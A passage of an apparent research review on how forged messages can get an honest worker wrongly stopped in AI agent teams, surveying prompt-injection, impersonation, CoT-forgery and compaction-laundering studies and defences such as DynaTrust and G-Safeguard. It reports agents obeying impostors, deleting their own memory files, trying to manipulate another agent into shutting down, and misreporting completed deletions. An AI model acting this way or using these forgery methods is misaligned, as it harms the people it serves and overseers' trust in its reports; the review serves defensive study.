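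Newer models may still have trouble with a related problem. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September card, reports that the model's relative weaknesses in an automated audit of its behaviour were cooperating with misuse and accepting claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. An orchestrator that acts on a forged message from B also accepts something it hasn't verified. But the audit dealt with claims about permission, not about which worker wrote a message, so it is weak evidence about wrongful termination.

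### How a wrongful stop scores as a defence

A forged message that contains a command can even improve a model's score if the orchestrator refuses the command and stops the worker named in the message.

Suppose a tester runs the migration job 100 times with each of two models, and the forum post always contains the request for passwords in B's name. The figures below are invented.

| What the orchestrator does | Older model | Newer model |
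|---|---|---|
| Sends the passwords and leaves B running | 10 runs | 0 runs |
| Refuses and leaves B running | 70 runs | 50 runs |
| Refuses and stops B | 20 runs | 50 runs |

A tester who counts only executed payloads would report that the attack success rate fell from 10 per cent with the older model to zero with the newer one. But the newer model stopped an innocent worker in half of its runs, compared with a fifth for the older model.

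Real models may not behave like this, and wrongful stops might become less common as executed payloads do. But a score based on executed payloads would be the same in either case. If stopping the named worker reliably avoids the payload, training against such a score could even encourage wrongful stops.

The missing information is easy to collect. The harness can log every stop with the worker's name and the time. The tester also needs to know whether the stop was justified, which is hard to establish in a real incident but easy in an experiment. If the tester plants the text only where A will read it, and checks that it never enters B's context, then B can't have followed it, and any stop that blames B for the request is wrongful.

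### Measures that would catch it

The most direct measure is the false termination rate, the share of correctly behaving workers that the orchestrator stops. This rate depends on which workers testers count. In the invented results for the newer model, the orchestrator wrongly stops B in 50 of 100 runs, so the rate is 50 per cent for B alone but about 17 per cent across all three workers. Testers should give both figures, because averaging over a large team can make a very effective attack on one worker look minor.

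Orchestrators also make mistakes without an attacker, so the tester should run the same job with a harmless forum post. If the orchestrator stops B in 5 per cent of those runs and in 50 per cent of the runs with the forged message, the attack accounts for 45 percentage points. The test also needs runs in which B really has gone wrong. Otherwise an orchestrator that never stops any worker would get a perfect score.

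Task completion under attack is the share of runs in which the team finishes the user's job correctly while the planted text is present. It reflects some damage that the false termination rate misses. For example, an orchestrator might leave B running but ignore its reports, which leaves no usable result even though B was never stopped.

Completion should be measured against a deadline, though. In one of the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B completed 96.2 per cent of its tasks under attack and 98.1 per cent normally, but it wrote about 315 times as many tokens under attack. The completion rate alone would have shown almost no effect. The migration job has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a team that loses B and starts again does eventually finish. The team meets a deadline of 100 minutes only if it keeps B's converted files, in which case it finishes after 90 minutes.

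Time to recover measures the delay from when the orchestrator stops the worker until the team is back where it was. In the migration example it is 10 or 40 minutes, depending on whether the replacement keeps B's files. The measure is useful because developers can shorten the delay by improving how the team saves and hands over work, even if the orchestrator keeps making mistakes.

If repeated stops keep the team from ever recovering, that run has no recovery time to include in an average. An average of only the other runs makes the team look quicker to recover than it is, so testers have to report the share of runs that never recover alongside the typical recovery time for those that do.

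## Why an orchestrator mistakes a forged message for a genuine one

The forged passage in A's report is a few sentences with B's name attached. To handle it correctly, the orchestrator has to realise that an outsider wrote it, which is difficult because of the way agent teams pass text around. Researchers have tested whether agents obey forged messages, record them as genuine or trust the wrong worker. None of the experiments below tested whether an orchestrator would stop a worker because of a forged message, so each result covers only part of wrongful termination.

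### Names are only text

The harness can identify A as the sender of the report, but not who wrote each sentence in it, so an attacker can insert text under B's name. *PCM* (2026) proposes a protocol in which agents attach evidence to their messages. In its example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. The request might come from an agent that has read an injection, or from another program using that agent's name, and the receiving agent pays in either case.

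*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested forged names on LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw. In its identity spoofing test (E12), an attacker sent an agent a forged approval in a trusted reviewer's name, with a request number and an instruction to skip verification. The attack counted as successful only if the agent then created a marker file it had no authority to create, and it succeeded in all four frameworks. In a protected version, a separate reviewer agent wrote a structured record of what it had approved, and a coordinator checked this record before anything ran. With this check in place, the forged approval failed in all four.

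The unprotected agents relied on approvals written in text, so these results show what can happen when nothing checks the sender's name. They don't measure how often real products work this way. Lazer and colleagues used only one old model, GPT-4o mini, and don't report how many trials they ran for this test.

The impersonation attack in *TAMAS* also relies on an unproven claim, a phrase attributing the user's request to someone in authority. *TAMAS* tested ten models on 50 impersonation cases each, ten from each of five fields such as finance and healthcare. Under Magentic-One, an AutoGen design with a central orchestrator, the attack succeeded in 44 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model, with an average of 78 per cent. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded, supported by checks on which tools the agents had called.

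The authority phrase may not explain much of this result, because direct injections, which don't depend on a claim of authority, succeeded slightly more often under the same orchestrator. A forged message from B would be an indirect injection, and those succeeded less often, 27 per cent of the time. The models in *TAMAS*, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B, were already old when it came out.

A model might trust the sender's name in a message because it doesn't reliably register where text came from. Developers mark each part of the context with a role, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, using tags that attackers normally can't forge. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how these tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of web text in the tags for each of five roles and trained a simple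 classifier, or probe, to recognise the role from the activity. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

The researchers then hid a command in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They used the same command each time, to send a private file to an outside server, but surrounded it with one of 212 framings. About a quarter of the framings presented the command as the user's. When the researchers ranked all the framings by how strongly the probe scored the command as the user's, the top 5 per cent all came from that quarter. In 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest probe scores and 70 per cent of the time in the group with the highest. A mere claim about who was speaking could therefore shift the model's internal activity in the same direction as a genuine tag.

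The five roles in this experiment were the system, the user, the model's reasoning, its answers and tool output. None of them identifies an individual worker, so a harness usually has to label a message from worker B by writing B's name in ordinary text, which an attacker can also do.

### Forgeries can copy the team's style

A worker's messages often have a recognisable format, such as a status line followed by a list of changed files, and an attacker can copy that format.

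Ye and colleagues found that an injected order can be much more effective when it comes with fake reasoning that resembles the target model's own. They call this attack CoT Forgery, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", a model's written reasoning. In one test, an agent had to summarise a web page containing an order to upload a private file. The order alone succeeded 26 per cent of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0 to 2 per cent of the time on every other model tested. When they added fake reasoning that justified the upload, the rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent.

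Success depended heavily on style. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, the fake reasoning worked 61 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent after another model reworded it to remove the target's habits of phrasing without changing the argument. The quality of the argument mattered much less. Justifications as absurd as the colour of the user's shirt did almost as well as plausible ones.

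The probes gave a similar result on four open models. They rated text written in a user's style as 76 to 88 per cent likely to be the user's, even when it was inside the tags for tool output.

Ye and colleagues didn't test imitations of a worker's reports, which may have a less distinctive style than a model's reasoning. But an attacker might not need to imitate the reports well. If A paraphrases the forged passage, the new version will sound like the team's other messages because a team member wrote it.

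Copying the format of a genuine message doesn't always fool an agent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to mislead agents that had email accounts and access to files and the chat service Discord. One researcher sent an agent fake configuration commands and tags that imitated an administrator's override. The agent replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority" and refused more than 14 variations.

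The researcher asked for openly harmful things, such as instructions for stealing cars, so the agent could refuse because of the content alone. A forged report of failure has no harmful content that would prompt a refusal.

### Quoting and summarising hide the origin

If A paraphrases the forum post, its report may not mention the forum. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this "provenance loss". Later readers see the same claim but can't tell whether it came from outside material, a model's inference or someone with authority.

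*Weird Machine Compositors* (2026) describes how a stranger's text can become trusted in automated workflows. A stranger fills in a public form, one step adds information to the entry, another formats a reply, and a last step sends it using the company's credentials. Each step gives its input the same trust as its own context, so the stranger's text ends up fully trusted although no step explicitly granted that trust.

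A worker can do this clean-up for the attacker. In the message injection test by Lazer and colleagues (E11), an agent read a project summary in which the attacker had planted a request to open a protected file, along with a justification and a claim of administrative authority. The agent extracted these details into a structured handoff and passed it to a second agent that could read files. The attack counted as successful if the second agent opened the protected file and disclosed its contents in the final report. This happened in all four frameworks, but in none of them when the sending agent's authority was checked before the handoff. As in E12, the only model tested was GPT-4o mini and the number of trials is not given.

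An orchestrator can also mistake who wrote a message after its own context is summarised. When an agent's context fills up on a long job, the harness has a model summarise the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, compared how nine coding agents prepare the conversation for this step. Five turn it into one long string of plain text, with a label before each message to record who wrote it. They don't check whether a web page contains the same label, so an attacker can put a line in a page that looks like a message from the user. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field that a web page can't alter.

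Dabirsiaghi planted a false approval from the user in material the agents read, then ran each agent's summariser 15 times in total across three recent models. A language model judged whether each summary recorded the approval as the user's own. Between 87 and 100 per cent of summaries did so in the five plain-text agents, and none did in the other four. In an earlier test on pi, one of the plain-text agents, summaries attributed the same words to the user 87 per cent of the time with the forged label and 6 per cent without it.

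Agents that worked from these summaries treated forged lines much like genuine ones. In one experiment, the line was an instruction to leave a folder alone, although the agent's task required editing a file there. In another, the line was an approval for a command that downloaded and ran a program.

| Origin of the line | Plan avoided the file (48 runs) | Ran the command, short conversation | Ran the command, long conversation |
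|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from the user | 98% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Forged | 92% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No such line | 6% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The folder experiment comes close to denial of service, because the agent planned to leave legitimate work undone and no harmful code ran. It differs from wrongful termination because the agent obeyed a forged order that appeared to come from the user, who has the authority to give one. An orchestrator that compacts its context might turn A's account of a message from B into a plain statement that B has failed, but Dabirsiaghi didn't test forged worker messages.

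Warnings can also survive a summary. When Dabirsiaghi ran the whole attack in the real pi program, the agent read the planted page, compacted its context and carried on working. It ran the command only about half the time, because its earlier objections to the page often made it into the summary. The wording of A's report could matter in the same way. If A writes that a forum post contained a passage written to look like a message from B, the orchestrator has the information it needs to recognize the forgery.

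### The orchestrator sees reports instead of the work

An orchestrator mostly sees what workers write about their work, which makes it hard to check a false report of failure against what B has done. Genuine reports are often wrong too. *PCM* points out that language models sometimes report tool results that never occurred. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Ash reported that it had deleted a secret when the data was still recoverable. It also announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but kept responding. An orchestrator that often sees such errors has less reason to treat a strange message that appears to come from B as a forgery.

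*Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, the source of the file-deletion run described earlier, measured how often an orchestrator receives any evidence against a bad report. In each of its 1,890 benchmark tasks, an orchestrator has four workers, one with a risky goal and three that serve the user. The researchers tested eight models as orchestrators, each in up to three harnesses, for a total of 16 model-harness combinations and 27,826 valid runs.

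In OpenCode, the harness that ran all eight models, the orchestrator had no evidence contradicting any worker in 73.2 per cent of tasks when it could choose which workers to consult. Even when it had to consult all four, it had no such evidence in 48.8 per cent of tasks. It never reassigned the work without such evidence.

The harness also affected what the orchestrator saw. The orchestrator could see a safer answer than the risky one in 65.6 per cent of tasks in OpenCode, 51.3 per cent in Pi (the same program as Dabirsiaghi's pi) and 20.0 per cent in OpenClaw, even when the harness had started every worker it asked for. A forged message from B would be harder to recognise in a harness that returns so little, because the orchestrator might have nothing from the real B to compare it with.

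### Roles and reputations stand in for proof

A message also seems more credible when it appears to come from the agent responsible for the work it describes. If B's job is migrating code, the orchestrator would expect B to report a failed migration. The attacker gets this credibility by using B's name.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* shows how much a label can influence an orchestrator. The harness displayed a description of each worker, such as whether its model came from the same family as the orchestrator's. With true family labels, the orchestrator obtained the risky worker's answer in 25.9 per cent of tasks. With reversed labels, so that outsiders appeared to be family and vice versa, it did so in 74.6 per cent. The reversal had a smaller effect on the final action, which the risky answer determined in 25.3 per cent of tasks, up from 18.1 per cent. Some of the difference may not come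 from the labels, because the set of workers also changed in the study's worked examples.

Orchestrators also stuck with the risky worker when another worker's evidence contradicted its answer. They adopted the risky answer or let the risky worker carry it out in 72.0 per cent of these runs, averaged over the 16 combinations. The lowest rate was 48.0 per cent, and Kimi K2.6 did this in every such run.

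In tests with one model, MiniMax-M3, the harm score rose in all three harnesses when the researchers proved that the labels were genuine. It rose from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode but by only 0.2 in OpenClaw. This is probably because the proof made the labels more persuasive without making the worker's advice safer. Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 scores, although the final harm score got slightly worse in two harnesses.

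Misplaced trust could work for or against worker B. An orchestrator that relies on labels may accept a forged message as genuine because it has B's name on it. But an orchestrator that keeps a worker despite contrary evidence may also keep B despite a forged report of failure. The study can't show which tendency is stronger, because nobody in it forged a message to discredit a worker that was behaving correctly.

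### Two cases from *Agents of Chaos*

A false name did much more damage in one case that Shapira and colleagues describe. Ash, which ran on the model Kimi K2.5, had refused to give a researcher sensitive information. The researcher changed their Discord display name to Chris, the name of Ash's owner, and tried again in the same channel. Ash saw that the account's user ID had not changed and refused again.

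The researcher then used the false name to open a new private channel. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there, and it judged the researcher by name and tone. It accepted a request to shut down the system, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

Discord's user IDs don't change with the display name, so Ash could have detected the impostor both times. It did so only when it could compare the ID with one it had already seen. An orchestrator that has compacted its context, or taken over a job from another session, might likewise have nothing earlier to compare with a message from B.

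The case is a single success. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one of them found a way. The agents' setup also went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people write to an agent directly. The attacker posed as the owner, whose orders an agent should follow, whereas a worker's message would normally carry less authority.

In another case, a researcher acting as an attacker used Ash against other agents. The researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways. One holiday required Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and Ash emailed an agent called Flux to try to get it to do so. According to the original paper, Ash complied readily. In a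 revised text, Shapira and colleagues report that Ash refused about half the time, and that the researcher reworded the instructions after refusals until Ash complied.

This case resembles wrongful termination because the attacker wanted agents to stop working. But this attack depended on Ash's obedience. Ash carried out the planted instruction, and each of its refusals protected Flux. In wrongful termination, the orchestrator can refuse everything the attacker asks and still cause the harm by blaming B. Ash also didn't mistake the attacker's text for a message from Flux.

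The constitution led to another incident, in which Ash accepted false accusations. The researcher added a table of "banned members" with alleged reasons, such as violence or privacy violations, and asked Ash to enforce it. Ash removed several people from the server, including researchers in the study. An orchestrator might accept a forged report about B just as uncritically, although Ash was again following a request.

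### Would a stronger model notice?

Some of these experiments used weak models, and current models resist most of the injections in developers' tests. Stronger orchestrators will probably also get better at noticing forged messages, but after noticing a malicious passage, they will still have to work out who wrote it.

Two agents in *Agents of Chaos*, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, were much better at noticing manipulation than at checking identity. A researcher emailed them, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and warning that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents correctly recognised the email as an attempt at manipulation and refused to cooperate. They then confirmed their conclusion by asking the Discord account whether it was really Andy, but an impostor using the account would have given the same answer.

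This case is partly reassuring for the migration job. The agents kept trusting the identity they already knew, so an attacker who warns that an impostor is using B's name might fail in the same way. But the agents reached the right answer without a sound way of checking it.

Ye and colleagues similarly distinguish between recognising an attack and registering where text came from. A model can refuse to upload a private file because it recognises a common type of attack, without registering that the request came from a web page. They conclude that current defences work mainly by recognising such attacks, which would explain why the same models resisted ordinary injections but failed when the attacker added fake reasoning. Their probes covered only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The fake reasoning also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, but less often, in 17 to 52 per cent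 of harmful chat requests. Today's leading models are considerably stronger than these, and may register the source of text better.

The compaction experiments provide some evidence on newer models. When Dabirsiaghi gave summarisers a conversation in plain text, a rule against following injected instructions reduced the share of forged lines they attributed to the user from 83 to 62 per cent for OpenAI's model, but only from 53 to 46 per cent for Anthropic's. A summariser could notice an injection and still record the wrong author. Claude Opus 5's content filter refused to summarise the conversation in 10 of 18 attempts. This blocked the attack, but an agent that can't compact a full context may also be unable to finish the user's job.

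However, when the harness kept each message's role in a separate field, recent models never attributed the forged line to the user in 60 runs. This is the best evidence that models can correctly identify who wrote a message if they have a reliable record. It seems to conflict with the finding by Ye and colleagues that style influences models more than tags do. The difference may come from the models or from the tests, since a summariser recording who said what is doing a different task from an agent deciding whether to act.

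These role fields wouldn't be enough to protect B, because A's report and the forged message inside it share a single role.

Models can also get authorship wrong without an attack. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer describes asking Claude to list the worst typos in a draft article. Claude listed five, wrote itself a message saying that they were intentional and that it should publish, and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, Claude said Dwyer had written the message. In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer argues that this fault is different from hallucination or missing permission checks. This is one developer's account, but nothing in the message was malicious, so better attack detection wouldn't have helped.

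If A's report leaves out that the claim came from the forum, the orchestrator can't identify the source from its context, even if it is a stronger model. It could still ask A where the claim came from or look at the files B has converted. Stronger models may make fewer mistakes, mainly because they are better at deciding when to check.

Most of the evidence doesn't address why an orchestrator mistakes a forged message for a genuine one. *TAMAS* and the tests by Lazer and colleagues record whether agents carried out forbidden actions, and an agent can pass by refusing a request because of its content, without knowing who made it. The work on role confusion and compaction examines only whether a model can tell the user's words from other text. To test for this mistake, researchers could give an orchestrator the same passage in different runs, written by B in some and by a stranger in others,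 and ask it to name the author before it decides whether to stop any agent.

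## When suspicion is a good reason to stop a worker

An orchestrator's decision to stop worker B over a malicious message in B's name can be reasonable even if it is wrong about B. The orchestrator has to act before it knows whether B is compromised, meaning that B has begun to follow an attacker's instructions. If it stops workers too readily, outsiders can disrupt the team, but if it waits, a real attack continues.

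### The case for stopping at once

The argument for stopping a suspect worker immediately has four premises:

1. Workers read text written by strangers, so any of them could become compromised.
2. A compromised worker can do serious harm within seconds, and some of that harm, such as leaking passwords, is permanent.
3. The orchestrator has no quick and reliable way to find out whether a worker is compromised.
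4. Stopping an honest worker costs little, because the orchestrator can start a replacement.

If all of this is true, waiting risks a large loss to avoid a small one, so the orchestrator should stop a worker as soon as it has any reason for suspicion. Companies use the same reasoning when they lock an employee's account after a strange login and investigate afterwards.

The objection to this rule is that anyone who can put text in front of the team and guess a worker's role can make that worker look suspicious and get it stopped. Stops may also do more harm than the rule assumes. One stop may do little, but the attacker may be able to trigger another whenever a replacement starts, and repeated stops can keep a job from ever finishing.

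Stopping a worker at the first suspicion disrupts harmless work even when no messages are forged, because honest agents sometimes look suspicious. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy of isolating an agent after a single failed check. The policy blocked 94.8 per cent of attacks, but it also flagged 15.3 per cent of harmless tasks as malicious. Teams using it completed 66.5 per cent of their harmless tasks correctly, compared with 85.4 per cent for teams with no defence.

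### How sure the orchestrator should be

Whether to stop B depends on how likely B is to be compromised and how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that B is compromised, given all the evidence available to the orchestrator. Let F be the harm from stopping an uncompromised worker, and M the harm from leaving a compromised one running.

If the orchestrator stops B, it loses F only if B was honest, so the average cost is (1 − p) × F. If it leaves B running, it loses M only if B was compromised, so the average cost is p × M. Stopping is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

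p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the orchestrator should stop B only when B is more likely than not to be compromised. The threshold falls to 20 per cent if M is four times F, and to 1 per cent if M is 99 times F.

F depends partly on how the team saves its work. In the migration example, a wrongful stop after 40 minutes sets the team back 10 minutes if the replacement can use B's files and 40 minutes if it can't. If leaving a compromised worker running would do damage equivalent to a 40-minute setback, the threshold is 20 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second. A team that saves its work well can therefore stop a worker on weaker evidence.

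### What forgeries do to an alarm

The orchestrator usually has to estimate p from evidence. An alarm here means anything that makes a worker look compromised, such as a malicious request in its name. As an invented example, suppose that 1 per cent of workers become compromised, and that an alarm appears in 80 per cent of runs with a compromised worker and 0.5 per cent of runs with an honest one.

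In 10,000 runs, 100 workers are compromised and 80 of them set off an alarm. The other 9,900 are honest, and about 50 of them set off an alarm by accident. Of the 130 workers with alarms, 80 are compromised, so p is about 62 per cent.

Now suppose attackers begin planting forged messages, which raises the alarm rate for honest workers to 5.5 per cent. About 545 honest workers now set off alarms, along with the same 80 compromised ones, and p falls to about 13 per cent. If M is four times F, the threshold is 20 per cent. The same alarm therefore justifies stopping B before the forgeries begin but not afterwards, even though B's behaviour has not changed.

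The table shows the total loss from mistakes over 10,000 runs, in multiples of F. Even if the orchestrator stops every worker that sets off an alarm, its total includes the loss from the 20 compromised workers that never set one off.

| | M is 4 times F: stop on every alarm | M is 4 times F: ignore alarms | M is 20 times F: stop on every alarm | M is 20 times F: ignore alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
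| No forgeries | 130 | 400 | 450 | 2,000 |
| With forgeries | 625 | 400 | 945 | 2,000 |

With forgeries and moderate stakes, an orchestrator that obeys every alarm does worse than one with no alarm at all. At higher stakes, once M is more than about 6.8 times F, the threshold drops below 13 per cent and the orchestrator should obey the alarm again, although it will stop nearly seven honest workers for every compromised one. Obeying it would be sensible for a worker that can transfer money or delete a customer database. If M is more than 99 times F, the orchestrator should by the same rule stop workers before any alarm has appeared, since 1 per cent of them are compromised anyway. A company in that position should give its workers less access.

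Forgeries can also help an attacker who wants to do more than delay the work. If false alarms become so common that the orchestrator rightly ignores them, it will also ignore the alarm when a worker really is compromised.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation compares only stopping B with leaving it running, although pausing B may be better than either. It also assumes that stopping B prevents all of M. If B has already sent out the passwords, stopping it can't undo that, so M should include only the harm still to come.

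The alarm rates are harder to justify. A developer can estimate how often honest workers set off alarms by accident, but the number of forgeries depends on attackers, who may adapt to the orchestrator's policy. If the orchestrator stops a worker on every alarm, attackers have a reason to forge them, and the alarm rate for honest workers will probably rise. A rate measured before an attack is therefore a poor estimate of the rate during one.

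The calculation also assumes that forgeries are equally likely to name honest and compromised workers. It ignores the few extra alarms that forgeries cause among compromised workers, though including them would barely change p. But if an attacker targeted one company and put a forged message about B in every run, an alarm would appear whether or not B was compromised, and p would stay at the original 1 per cent.

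Finally, the rule compares average costs, so a company that one leak could bankrupt may reasonably stop workers at a lower probability than the formula gives.

### Systems that isolate suspects automatically

Several research groups have built software that decides which agents to isolate. Their results help show how accurate the software's alarms can be, but most of the tests used older models and attackers who were not trying to get an honest agent removed.

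*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pattern of the whole team's conversation to identify agents that may be under attack. After each round, it converts what each agent has written, and the messages between each pair of agents, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network, a model built for data about connected things, combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that write to it, then estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. G-Safeguard then stops high-risk agents from sending messages to the rest of the team.

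The researchers trained G-Safeguard's network on conversations in which they knew which agents were attackers. Its accuracy in recognising attackers was over 80 per cent in teams built with the CAMEL framework and mostly over 75 per cent in a test with poisoned memories. In teams answering general knowledge questions, G-Safeguard reduced the share of misbehaving agents under prompt injection by about 22 percentage points. But in one test of attacks through tools, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, the share rose from 21 to 29 per cent. The main results include no separate false positive rate, so they don't show how often G-Safeguard silenced an honest agent.

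The attackers in these tests spread false information, and none tried to get a colleague cut off. In the migration example, G-Safeguard might protect B, because the forged passage would appear in A's messages and count against A. But A would be in more danger of being cut off, even though it only quoted a forum post, because the system is meant to catch agents that have picked up false information as well as those that introduced it.

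Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, retested G-Safeguard against attackers that copied other agents' outputs with small changes of meaning. G-Safeguard's detection accuracy was 83 per cent in one team structure and 81 per cent in another, while their own method stayed above 90 per cent. It uses a separate model to judge whether each agent agreed with the messages it received, traces that agreement back from the team's final answer, and isolates agents whose scores differ sharply from the rest. This works if the majority is right. If the team had already accepted a false account of B's progress, B's honest report would stand out. Wu and colleagues didn't test this case.

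### Waiting for a pattern

An orchestrator is less likely to stop an honest worker if it waits for several alarms. The system in *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does this by keeping a record of each agent's messages. A separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads every message, and the system records the model's attention weights, which measure how much it draws on each part of a text. Six simple classifiers use these weights to look for factual errors, contradictions, irrelevance, bias, unclear wording and poor writing. The system blocks any message that a classifier flags, but removes an agent only after flagging more than 80 per cent of that agent's messages over the last 20 queries.

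The classifiers caught 77 to 90 per cent of malicious messages and wrongly flagged about 7 to 10 per cent of messages in runs without an attack. The system still removed every agent it was meant to catch, and removed no honest agents in runs without an attack, because it judged each agent on a long record of messages. If an honest agent sends 20 messages and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of a false flag, the chance that at least 17 are flagged is less than one in a trillion.

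The same record would hinder an attacker with one forum post, who would need to make most of B's recent messages look bad. But it also delays the decision to stop a worker, so a compromised one can stay in the team for many more queries, with only the message filter to limit the damage. Waiting therefore makes sense when M builds up slowly, but not when one message can leak a password.

The perfect detection rate includes the removal of some innocent agents. In the AutoInject attack, the attacker rewrites the messages that an agent sends. In Agent-in-the-Middle, the interception attack by He and colleagues, the attacker alters only the messages that the victim receives. The trust system removed the victim every time in both attacks, and the tests counted each removal as a success. Removing the victim stops the bad messages for a while, but an attacker who can still reach the channel can do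 the same to a replacement.

These tests come close to wrongful termination, but the attackers had unusual access and wanted to spoil the team's answers, not to get the victim removed. He, Dai and colleagues also discuss, but didn't test, attackers who know about the trust system and write subtler messages or behave well at first. They don't consider that an attacker might frame another agent.

### Trust that falls faster than it rises

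Li and colleagues propose a system called DynaTrust as an alternative to immediate isolation. It gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1. A small model screens every instruction that one agent sends another. If the instruction isn't clearly harmless, a jury of agents with relevant expertise votes on it, and votes from trusted, confident jurors count for more. The sender's trust score is its accumulated good evidence divided by all its evidence, with bad evidence weighted much more heavily than good. When the score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts the agent off and starts a replacement with the same role and an empty memory.

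Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming tasks, with four frameworks and five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attackers were sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger appears. DynaTrust blocked 92.4 per cent of attacks on average, slightly fewer than immediate isolation, but it flagged only 2.2 per cent of harmless tasks and left the completion rate almost unchanged at 84.9 per cent. In one run with 20 attacks over 100 turns, it didn't isolate the malicious agent until turn 69.

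DynaTrust's lower false positive rate makes a large difference under the stopping rule. If 1 per cent of tasks involve an attack, the chance that an alarm is correct is about 30 per cent for DynaTrust and 6 per cent for the strict policy. With M at four times F, only DynaTrust's alarm justifies a stop. These figures are rough because the published rates count blocked attacks and flagged tasks, not compromised workers. In the experiments, one sample in six was an attack, which would raise the strict policy's figure to about 55 per cent, so an alarm that looks dependable in testing can still be wrong most of the time in ordinary use, where attacks are less common.

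DynaTrust's false positives were accidents too, because no attacker in the tests tried to lower an honest agent's score. Its heavy penalties could make such an attack fairly easy. Suppose B has 20 units of good evidence and 1 of bad, which gives it a score of 0.95, and each new offence adds 10 units of bad evidence (an invented figure). Five forged offences would lower B's score to 0.28, and DynaTrust would isolate it. This would work only if the system attributed the forged messages to B because they carried its name. Otherwise A, which sent them, would lose trust instead.

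### Attackers who frame an honest agent

Some researchers have tested deliberate attempts to discredit an honest agent, though none of those tests used a message forged in the target's name. Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call one such attack "targeted suppression" in *GroupGuard*. Malicious members of a team repeatedly question one honest colleague, whether or not the colleague is right. With two attackers in a team of five, the team chose a wrong answer in 43 to 51 per cent of cases on average, depending on the model. The experiment measured how often the team chose a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how often a team would have expelled the target.

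The GroupGuard defence first looks for a victim, an agent that receives unusually many attacks, mostly from a few colleagues, while its support from the team falls sharply. It then investigates those colleagues. Before isolating any of them, it asks them trap questions that malicious agents tend to answer differently from honest ones. Its detection accuracy was at most 88 per cent across the attacks Tao and colleagues studied.

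The trap questions could help in the migration example, since A and B would probably both answer as honest agents do. But if an attacker forges a message in which B reports that it is compromised, the defence might never start looking for accusers, because the message looks like a confession and there is no accuser to find.

Reputation systems face a similar attack when agents rate one another. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, simulated slanderers that gave every other agent the lowest possible rating. Their system, Cairn, limits the effect of each rating, so one very bad rating lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.458. Cairn condemned almost no honest agents while slanderers were a minority, but it condemned nearly all honest agents once slanderers were close to half the population. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested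 slander on actual language models in a cooperation game, where two colluding agents praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. Most models still did better than the colluders because they compared reports and discounted the invented ones.

Both results suggest that requiring several independent reports protects honest agents. In an agent team, though, reports can look independent when they aren't. If three workers open the same forum post and each repeats its claim about B, the orchestrator receives three reports that all come from one stranger's post. Agents can also spread an accusation themselves. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which a researcher posing as an agent's owner invented a serious accusation against a named person, and the agent emailed it to its entire contact list. The target was a human, but an agent could send other agents a false claim about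 B in the same way.

Limits on punishment may not help either if an attacker can keep producing evidence. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases run by agents, sets a maximum probability that an honest or malfunctioning agent will receive a serious sanction. Its informal argument is that violations must build up within 50 rounds, malfunctioning agents are quarantined instead, and the system can later correct its mistakes. These safeguards work well for occasional errors, but an attacker who can forge violations can keep adding them until there are enough for a serious sanction.

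A false accusation can even produce real evidence against a worker. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how agents respond when wrongly told that their finished work is faulty, and scored only runs in which the work was correct before the accusation. Some agents accepted the accusation and damaged the work while trying to correct it. If the orchestrator passes on a forged complaint about B's code, B might break working files trying to fix them, and the orchestrator would then find damage that seems to confirm its suspicion.

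### Shifting blame without forging a name

An attacker that already controls one agent can use an honest agent to cause harm. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, studied this in teams without an orchestrator, where each agent does part of a task and passes the rest on. A malicious agent could return a wrong answer itself or instruct an honest agent to return it. The first method always worked when the task reached the malicious agent, but made the culprit obvious. The second worked 86 per cent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and failed mainly when the honest agent noticed that the answer was false. When it worked, an investigator who blamed whichever agent delivered the answer would stop the honest agent instead of the malicious one.

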